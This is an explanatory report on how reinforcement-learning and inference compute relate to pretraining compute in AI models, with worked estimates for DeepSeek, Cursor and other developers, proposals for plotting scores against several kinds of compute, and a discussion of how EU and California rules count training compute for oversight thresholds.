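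EvoLM also provides evidence in the dispute over ability. Beyond four passes through the RL training data, scores with 16 attempts fell while the share of correct answers kept rising, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But reinforcement learning could still raise the 16-attempt score overall. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion general tokens solved 34.5% of problems within 16 attempts before reinforcement learning and 45.1% after.

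Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which had nearly equal pretraining compute, give a similar result at a much larger scale. Tan and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning on mathematics to the fine-tuned versions of both families. The largest Llama model peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems and the largest Qwen model at about 59%. According to the fitted formulas, ten times more RL compute removes about 16% of the Llama model's errors and 21% of the Qwen model's. The two families' earlier fine-tuning also differed, so pretraining data may account for only part of the gap.

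In these experiments, pretraining compute strongly affected what reinforcement learning could achieve, provided the extra compute went into task-relevant text or a larger model. But it did not determine the score by itself, even when RL compute was the same. In chess, pretraining loss was a much better predictor than compute, though developers of leading models rarely publish it, and losses measured on different text are not comparable.

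## How much compute post-training uses and how to count it

Formulas that combine pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL) require each model's RL compute, which few developers publish. The available figures suggest that the first reasoning models made large gains with little added training compute, but this is no longer true of every model. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). By early 2026, Cursor had reported that post-training one of its models took more compute than pretraining the base model.

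### Counting the operations in one run

For a model with N active parameters, generating attempts takes about 2N operations per token, and updating the model on them takes about 6N, as in pretraining. For a whole run,

RL compute ≈ attempts × tokens per attempt × (2N + 6N)

DeepSeek's R1-Zero can serve as the example. Each of its 10,400 training steps used 512 attempts, and the model has 37 billion active parameters. If the average attempt was 8,000 tokens long, the run took

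attempts: 10,400 × 512 ≈ 5.3 million

tokens: 5.3 million × 8,000 ≈ 43 billion

compute: 43 billion × 8 × 37 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is 0.4% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The answer length is an assumption, because *DeepSeek-R1* gives the average only as a chart. Epoch AI estimated from an earlier version of that chart that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps and reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of those steps. Answers grew longer after that, but 8,000 tokens is probably still a somewhat high estimate of the average for the whole run.

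The formula also leaves out two sources of compute. DeepSeek ran a reference copy of the model over every attempt to keep the new version from drifting too far, which adds about 2N FLOP per token. V3's attention mechanism is unusually compute-intensive during generation and could add nearly as much again at these lengths. Including both raises the total to about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of pretraining compute.

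A much higher figure for R1 still circulates. In January 2025, before DeepSeek had published these settings, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that the first RL run used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 20% of pretraining. It assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts at each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project. That makes 65,536 attempts per step, 128 times the actual number. Epoch AI called this assumption its biggest source of uncertainty, but expected an error of perhaps a factor of 2.

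### Why chip time tells a different story

DeepSeek also disclosed how long its chips ran, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 chip-hours, on 512 chips for a little over eight days. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, all three cost $294,000. Epoch AI calculates that V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million H800 chip-hours, which would cost about $5.3 million at the same price.

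R1-Zero therefore used 3.8% as much chip time as V3's pretraining but only about 0.4% as many operations. The difference comes from utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Pretraining reached about 23%, while R1-Zero reached about 2% if the 8,000-token assumption is right.

Generation is hard to run efficiently because a model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, and because some attempts are much longer than others. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, so the whole run took 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, an attempt that reached the original limit of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes. DeepSeek used a faster generation method to reduce the time the longest attempts took, but many chips may still have been idle for part of each round while those attempts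 finished.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints, 12.5% and 25%, reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time per FLOP, so a reinforcement learning run with 10% of pretraining's FLOP would need 20% of its chip time. The paper's appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10%, which fits R1-Zero better. At the geometric midpoint of that range, about 3%, the same run would need around 80% of pretraining's chip time.

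FLOP figures thus understate the cost of reinforcement learning. When a developer discloses reinforcement learning's share of cost, its share of operations is probably smaller.

### Estimates from o1 to Composer 2.5

The table lists post-training or RL compute relative to pretraining. "Disclosed" means the developer published the figure, "estimated" means it comes from an outside analyst, and "inferred" means it follows only indirectly from other evidence.

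| Date | Model | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | Most language models | About 1% | Estimated |
| December 2024 | o1 | Probably under 20% | Inferred |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 5.5% of chip time | Disclosed chip hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | Ten times o1's RL compute | Ratio disclosed, share unknown |
| By May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Estimated from disclosed chip hours |
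| By May 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Estimated |
| First half of 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | Estimated |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" | Disclosed without figures |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10% to 200% | Estimated |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of cost | Disclosed |
| January 2026 | Qwen models | About 5% | Estimated |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Disclosed |
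| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Secondhand report |

The figure for o3 comes from OpenAI's chart of AIME accuracy for o1 and o3, which shows o3 at ten times o1's training compute. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Epoch AI argues that the chart's compute axis must show RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%, which a model with so little total training could hardly do. The tenfold ratio doesn't determine how large o3's RL compute was relative to its pretraining compute. Ord's illustration of 1% for o1 and 10% for o3 fits the ratio, but so do 20% and 200%.

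Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the lower end in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that every company was spending little on this stage, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1-Zero's $202,000 falls within that range. He also wrote that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

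A model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to its RL compute. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra performed about as well as R1 and o1, and its RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI converted this to about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, Llama 3.1-405B. The conversion assumes 30% utilisation, so the true figure may be several times lower. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 RL steps with 512 attempts each, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both models needed less RL because they had first been trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Llama-Nemotron Ultra imitated R1, and Phi-4-reasoning imitated o3-mini.

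In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced that the company had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before. xAI gave no totals, so "pretraining scale" could mean that the two stages used equal compute, or only that reinforcement learning ran on as many chips as pretraining. According to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba said the cluster allowed ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival model had. Ba could only have guessed at that, since xAI's main rivals keep their amounts secret.

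Epoch AI puts GPT-5's post-training compute anywhere from 10% to 200% of its pretraining compute. This percentage can mislead because it also rises when pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In Epoch AI's illustration, the same $2 million of post-training is 1% of a $200 million pretraining run but 10% of a $20 million one.

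DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is firmer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost" and presents this as a remedy for the low post-training budgets of open models. If the cost refers to V3's original 2.66 million chip hours, the budget was more than 266,000 hours, at least 1.8 times the total for R1 and R1-Zero. Post-training's share was probably smaller in FLOP. A tenth of the cost would be about 5% of pretraining FLOP if reinforcement learning ran at half the utilisation of pretraining, and about 1% if it ran at a tenth, as R1-Zero apparently did.

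By Kourabi and Patel's account, other large developers had not scaled up post-training any further at that time. In January 2026 they put Qwen's post-training compute at around 5% of its pretraining compute. They thought Google had used less than 5% of pretraining compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and more for Gemini 3, though still little compared with other leading companies. They don't explain how they made these estimates.

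Cursor's models are the clearest exceptions to the claim that post-training adds little compute. The company reported that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the total compute went to Cursor's own training. That 85% includes both reinforcement learning and the continued pretraining described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that downloads its base model for free can also devote a high share of total compute to its own training on a budget well below that of the largest developers.

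For the leading models of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no split between pretraining and post-training.

### What belongs in the count

Two analysts with full access to a developer's records could still get different post-training totals for the same model, for example because they disagree about where pretraining ends. Before V3.2's post-training, DeepSeek trained the base model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. By the usual estimate, this took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6% of V3's original pretraining compute and around 17 times the compute of R1-Zero's RL run. Counting it as post-training would substantially change the post-training share of V3.2's compute.

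Cursor's continued pretraining is even harder to classify, because its purpose is to prepare the model for reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) tests the link between the two on a smaller Qwen model. The researchers gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then the same short fine-tuning and the same RL run. Copies that had become better at predicting the company's code earned higher rewards after RL. Continued pretraining uses the same method as pretraining, but Cursor applied it to a finished base model for one specialised use.

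Discarded attempts raise a smaller problem. When V3.2 had changed too much since generating a failed attempt, DeepSeek left that attempt out of the update. Some developers also discard attempts that hit the length limit, though Cursor keeps them. A discarded attempt still takes 2N operations per token to generate. If a developer generates 100 tokens and updates the model on only 60, the compute is

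100 × 2N + 60 × 6N = 560N

Counting only the attempts used in the update would give 480N. The higher figure better measures RL compute because the chips also generated the attempts that were discarded.

Teacher models can change the total far more. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on 800,000 examples that it had prepared for R1. If these averaged 8,000 tokens, two passes through them with a 32-billion-parameter model took

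6 × 32 billion × 12.8 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Adding the pretraining compute of V3, on which the teacher was built, would make the total about 1,300 times larger. But the same teacher also trained five other small models and served many users, so there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Epoch AI raises the same problem for large models that write synthetic training data for smaller ones. Developers also sometimes train on other models' output unintentionally. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

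DeepSeek trained R1 from the V3 base rather than from R1-Zero's weights, but it used R1-Zero's outputs to help create the examples for R1's first fine-tuning. R1's post-training took 46,000 chip hours, or 1.7% of pretraining, excluding R1-Zero's training run. Including that run raises the share to 5.5%.

Merging specialist models creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, each with a large reinforcement learning (RL) run. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through another RL run. If all seven runs were equally large, the final model's run would account for only a seventh of the total RL compute. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes separately trained specialists, so counting only the final model's training would miss much of the compute for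 both generations.

Failed runs and experiments are the largest omission when measuring what a model cost to develop. Denain and Wu calculated that final training runs, including post-training, made up about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development. The share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 GPU hours for R1 also leaves out earlier experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters.

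Failed runs matter less for predicting scores because they don't train the final model, though they do help the developer find a recipe that scores higher at the same compute. There is a stronger case for counting teacher and specialist models, because the final model learns directly from their outputs. Leaving them out makes a distilled model look as if it needed almost no training to reason well.

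### Did the growth of reinforcement learning slow down?

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Three successive tenfold increases in RL compute then change the total as follows:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
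|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first increase takes little compute, and the second is feasible. The third is not feasible for a developer whose total training compute grows about fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, because that allows an increase of only about 60% every four months. Growth in RL compute would then have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute. Epoch AI thought this might happen within a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

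The forecast's timing depended partly on the inflated figure for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP. At tenfold growth every three to five months, compute would take 7 to 11 months to rise from that figure to the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest training runs. From the corrected figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it would take 12 to 19 months, which moves the projected date from around the start of 2026 to the second half of that year. The correction matters less if OpenAI was well ahead of DeepSeek, as it may have been. In September 2025, Epoch AI repeated the forecast with a later date, writing that the growth probably couldn't last much more than another year.

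The first part of the forecast came true for some developers. If xAI's statement about Grok 4 means equal compute, xAI's reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining two months after the forecast. Cursor passed that point by early 2026, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google were apparently still far below it around the turn of the year. DeepSeek's disclosed share of cost rose from 5.5% for R1 to over 10% for V3.2 in eleven months. Unless the true figure was far above 10%, this growth was much slower than tenfold every few months, even though DeepSeek still had much room to expand.

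Nobody outside the companies can tell whether growth has slowed since then, because no large developer has published RL compute for a series of models. The supply of suitable problems, which Epoch AI had warned might run short, may also have limited growth. Cursor reports that Composer began to solve most of its training problems during the run, so the company had to select and create harder ones as it went. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

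Reasoning models were still improving at about 14 ECI points a year in November 2026, with no sign of the slowdown that Epoch AI had considered possible. Growth in RL compute may still have slowed, since developers have also improved their data and methods, and some have returned to larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI had also noted that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the early progress in reasoning models.

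## Proposals to plot scores against several kinds of compute

An analyst who knows a model's post-training compute could add it to the pretraining compute and plot scores against the total. The chart would still have one horizontal axis and a single slope, such as the 12 points per tenfold increase in compute that Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives for GPQA Diamond. Other proposals keep the kinds of compute separate, or use tokens or money instead of compute.

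| Proposal | What it predicts | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One training total | Score of a typical model with that total | Pretraining and post-training compute |
| Pretraining equivalents | How much pretraining would give the same score | The base model's compute and the benchmark's slope |
| Three kinds of compute | Score for any combination of pretraining, RL and inference | All three amounts for many models |
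| Matched token budgets | How a tested model's score changes with tokens | Repeated runs, but no training data |
| Cost per task | The best score for a given price | Token counts and current prices |

### Why adding the compute together misleads

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run added about 0.4% to V3's pretraining compute and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. On a chart of total training compute, the added compute moves the model to the right by log₁₀(1.004), or 0.0017 powers of ten. Even with Denain's slope for MATH Level 5, 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the predicted gain is 0.03 points.

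Total compute would predict scores better if every developer split it the same way between pretraining and RL, but the best split seems to change with the budget. In the chess experiments, the best RL share tended to rise with total compute. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, 2026) derives the best shares for a simplified mathematical model with pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. In that model, the best RL share doesn't consistently rise or fall as the budget grows, and the best split also depends on the quality of the supervision. Two developers with the same total compute could therefore both split it sensibly and still get different scores.

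RL compute itself has several uses, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds the total roughly constant while varying how much goes to a larger model, to more attempts, to updating the model or to judging the attempts. Judging takes little compute when an automatic check covers only the final answer, but it can take a lot when a second network grades each reasoning step.

Adding inference compute creates a different problem, because training happens once and inference recurs with every answer. To put both in one total, an analyst has to multiply the compute per answer by the number of answers. This total rises as more people use the model, even though the model's scores stay the same. Lifetime inference compute is useful for budgeting, but a plot meant to predict scores should use compute per answer.

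### How to draw and read three kinds of compute

*How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an article by Briski from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes separate scaling laws for pretraining, post-training and inference. Plotting scores against all three kinds of compute would require four dimensions. The simplest way to show them on paper is a row of panels, each for a fixed inference budget, such as 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens per answer. In each panel, the horizontal axis shows pretraining compute on a logarithmic scale, the vertical axis shows the score, and darker dots mark models with more RL compute.

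To see the effect of pretraining, the reader compares dots of the same shade from left to right. The effect of RL appears as the vertical distance between light and dark dots at the same horizontal position. For the effect of longer answers, the reader follows one model from panel to panel. If the three effects simply add up,

score = a + b × log₁₀ C_pre + r × log₁₀ C_RL + d × log₁₀ I

where C_pre is pretraining compute, C_RL is RL compute and I is inference compute per answer. The dots of each shade then lie on parallel lines, and every panel has the same pattern at a different height. If RL helps well-pretrained models more, as the joint law for chess implies, the lines for different shades spread apart towards the right.

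Panels with fixed token budgets hold inference compute only roughly constant, because larger models use more operations per token. A 10,000-token answer takes nearly four times as much compute from DeepSeek's V4-Pro as from V4-Flash.

Published plots cover parts of this design. Shen and colleagues plot chess scores in a separate panel for each model size, using colour to show pretraining compute and an open ring to mark each model before RL. Ruiloba Portilla plots the scores of released models against inference tokens, with a separate line for each band of training compute. Each point is the average of the ten best runs in a group. Groups with many runs therefore tend to score higher, since the ten best of 200 runs will usually beat the ten best of 12 even when the models are equally good on average.

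### An invented example in which two models swap rank

All the numbers in this example are invented. Model A has more pretraining, and model B has more RL.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| RL compute (FLOP) | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Score with 1,000 tokens | 40% | 30% |
| Score with 10,000 tokens | 48% | 48% |
| Score with 100,000 tokens | 56% | 66% |

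In every panel, A is a pale dot on the right and B is a dark dot on the left. A is higher in the first panel, they are level in the second, and B is higher in the third. A has about five times as much total training compute as B, so ranking them by that measure would be correct at 1,000 tokens and wrong at 100,000.

The additive formula can't produce this swap because it gives both models the same gain for each tenfold increase in tokens. A would stay 10 points ahead in every panel, but in the example A gains 8 points and B gains 18. To allow for this, the formula needs at least one more term, in which the benefit of tokens depends on training. Real models can cross in the same way, as the two versions of Qwen3.5-4B did between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens.

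B's pretraining equivalent also changes with the token budget, so a single figure is meaningless unless the budget is given. At 12 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, B's lead at 100,000 tokens makes it equivalent to a model like A with 6.8 times the pretraining compute. At 1,000 tokens, B is equivalent to a model like A with about a seventh of the pretraining compute.

Comparing the models by price moves the point where their scores cross. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 for A, the larger model, and $2 for B. The models then score the same at about half a cent per question, which buys about 550 tokens from A or 2,750 from B. Above that price, B scores higher.

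### Scores at matched token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, whose AISI study measured how leading models' scores rise with tokens, recommend publishing the whole curve instead of one score. They want evaluators to describe the rules on feedback and repeated answers, and to compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. Noam Brown makes a similar proposal in his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He also wants developers' preparedness frameworks, their internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use.

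An evaluator has to decide how far to extend each curve. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget, the cap:

growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

A model that scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.6% with 10 million is still gaining about 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth below 1 point per tenfold increase is described as weak. That threshold is low for a small benchmark. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks, two successes in the second half of the token budget are enough to classify the curve as still rising.

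AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the token budgets beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, which would reduce the tokens needed to plot a full curve. Five attempts at each of 100 questions, with a cap of 5 million tokens per attempt, can take up to 2.5 billion tokens for one model.

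Matched budgets are the most practical of these proposals for closed models, because outsiders can run the tests without knowing how the models were trained. But because the curves include no information about training, they don't explain why one model is better than another. They also can't be used to predict the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet, which was the main use of the old pretraining charts.

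### Scores against cost per task

ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis publish the cost of running their benchmarks alongside the scores. Cost is useful to someone choosing a model, since it reflects both the number of tokens used and the price per token. But comparing models on a cost plot can still be unfair if they weren't tested at the same cost. Forethought points out this problem in OpenAI's early ARC-AGI results, where o1 scored up to 32% and o3 up to 88%. The most expensive o3 setting used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 setting. That o3 setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would charge about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark.

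If two models' cost ranges overlap, comparing their curves shows what kind of progress a developer has made. A shift to the left means that the same scores have become cheaper by a constant factor. A steeper curve means that the saving grows at higher scores, and a higher plateau means that the model can reach scores that were not possible before. Forethought estimates that the curve mostly shifted left from o1-preview to o1, by a factor of about 3. It suggests adding curves for human performance and for simple repeated attempts.

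These plots should be dated because prices fall so fast. In January 2025, Forethought expected costs to fall by a factor of 4 a year, so a thousandfold drop would take about five years. Ruiloba Portilla later found that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index was falling by a median factor of 73 a year, which would shorten that to about 19 months. This estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gives a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 if it excludes the score level at which o1's very high cost distorts the trend.

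METR describes several ways to combine score and cost into one number. One of them, cost-of-pass, divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If one model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, a correct answer costs $2 on average. For a model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, the average is $3.33. The cheaper model is the better choice only if the user can recognise a correct answer and keep trying until one appears. Another measure, the expenditure horizon, is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same budget.

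### Why complete plots are still rare

Developers keep most of the necessary numbers secret, and outside estimates can be far off. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that people generally overestimate Claude's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some took much less. This is more than developers usually reveal, but an upper limit for "most" models isn't enough to place any of them on a plot.

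Inference compute is also hard to measure from outside. Developers of closed models usually hide the full chain of thought, so outsiders depend on the provider's token counts. Converting tokens to operations requires the number of active parameters, which is often secret. Combined indices leave out inference compute. For example, Epoch AI's published ECI data give one score per model, without a token budget or reasoning effort. The index shows the effect of longer answers only when a developer sells different settings as separate models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

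Even with full disclosure, there may be too few models to fill such a plot. Ruiloba Portilla's plot has ten bands of training compute and eight bands of tokens, or 80 groups per benchmark. Putting ten runs in each group would take 800 runs, and dividing each group into three levels of RL compute would raise the total to 2,400.

A fitted formula needs fewer runs than that, but it struggles when the three kinds of compute rise together. If the other two can predict a share R² of the variation in pretraining compute, the standard error of the pretraining slope grows by a factor of

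1 / √(1 − R²)

The least-squares line through 14 models had a slope of 4 points and a standard error of 3. With the same scatter, an R² of 0.9 would multiply the standard error by about 3.2, to more than 9 points, so the data couldn't show whether pretraining helps. Adding the missing variables would reduce the scatter, but probably not enough to offset this increase with so few models.

### How the law counts training compute

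Lawmakers have relied on a single measure, total training compute, to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute is classed as having systemic risk and faces stricter rules, unless its provider shows otherwise. Providers must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale of the Commission's guidelines on applying the rules (European Commission, 2025). A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps identify which models count as general-purpose.

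Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts compute used for work intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Compute used to answer users after release therefore doesn't count. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but not inference for users. Under both laws, a developer can give a released model ten times as many tokens per answer without changing its legal category.

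Counting post-training compute could put V4-Pro above the EU's threshold. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate, so post-training would need to add just over 3% to that. The estimated range for V3.2, 1% to 5% of pretraining compute, includes that figure. The Commission's guidelines include hardware-based and architecture-based methods of estimating compute, which could give very different results for RL. A hardware-based estimate for R1-Zero would be about ten times too high if it assumed the same utilisation as in pretraining.

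Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may itself become a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would be well above that threshold, since Cursor's own training reportedly accounted for 85% of the total compute. An RL run like R1-Zero's, at 0.4%, would be far below it despite the large gain in mathematics. The one-third figure is only a guide to the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

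The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

A model above a training compute threshold can now score lower than one below it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twice the EU's threshold, and gives it 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). V4-Flash-0731 scores 154, although its pretraining took about a quarter of the threshold.

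McCandlish draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's own models. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models and had left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers and also considering what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

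David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his objection that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that compliance costs would favour well-funded laboratories. Sacks also said that leading models take around 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. If McCandlish is right, most of this year's Claude models took less than a tenth of that. The concern about small companies is reasonable, but a revenue test can address it without raising the compute threshold. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

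Lawmakers could define the category by capability instead. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for updating the definition and warns that too broad a category would burden fairly harmless models. The EU already lets a provider above the threshold contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. But such evidence depends on the token budget, and testing with a small budget could make a model look safer than it is. Reliable capability tests also require a trained model, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts.

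Ruiloba Portilla argues for keeping the thresholds. The project was for a fellowship run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which itself proposes strict compute limits. In the data on released models, those with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. Ord had worried that inference could make a 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like a 10²⁷ FLOP one. At the exchange rates between training compute and tokens in those data, this would take roughly 4,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, and most models would stop improving long before that. The comparison covers mostly mathematics and science questions, so it is weak evidence about long agent tasks.

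Ruiloba Portilla considers another of Ord's concerns more serious: that a developer could use long, expensive inference to produce good reasoning examples, train a model of similar size on them, and repeat. Falling inference costs make this easier. The EU's total would include the compute used to generate such data, but SB 53's definition doesn't explicitly include it.

MIRI's proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the first limit, but R1-Zero's RL run used about an eighth of the compute allowed by the second.
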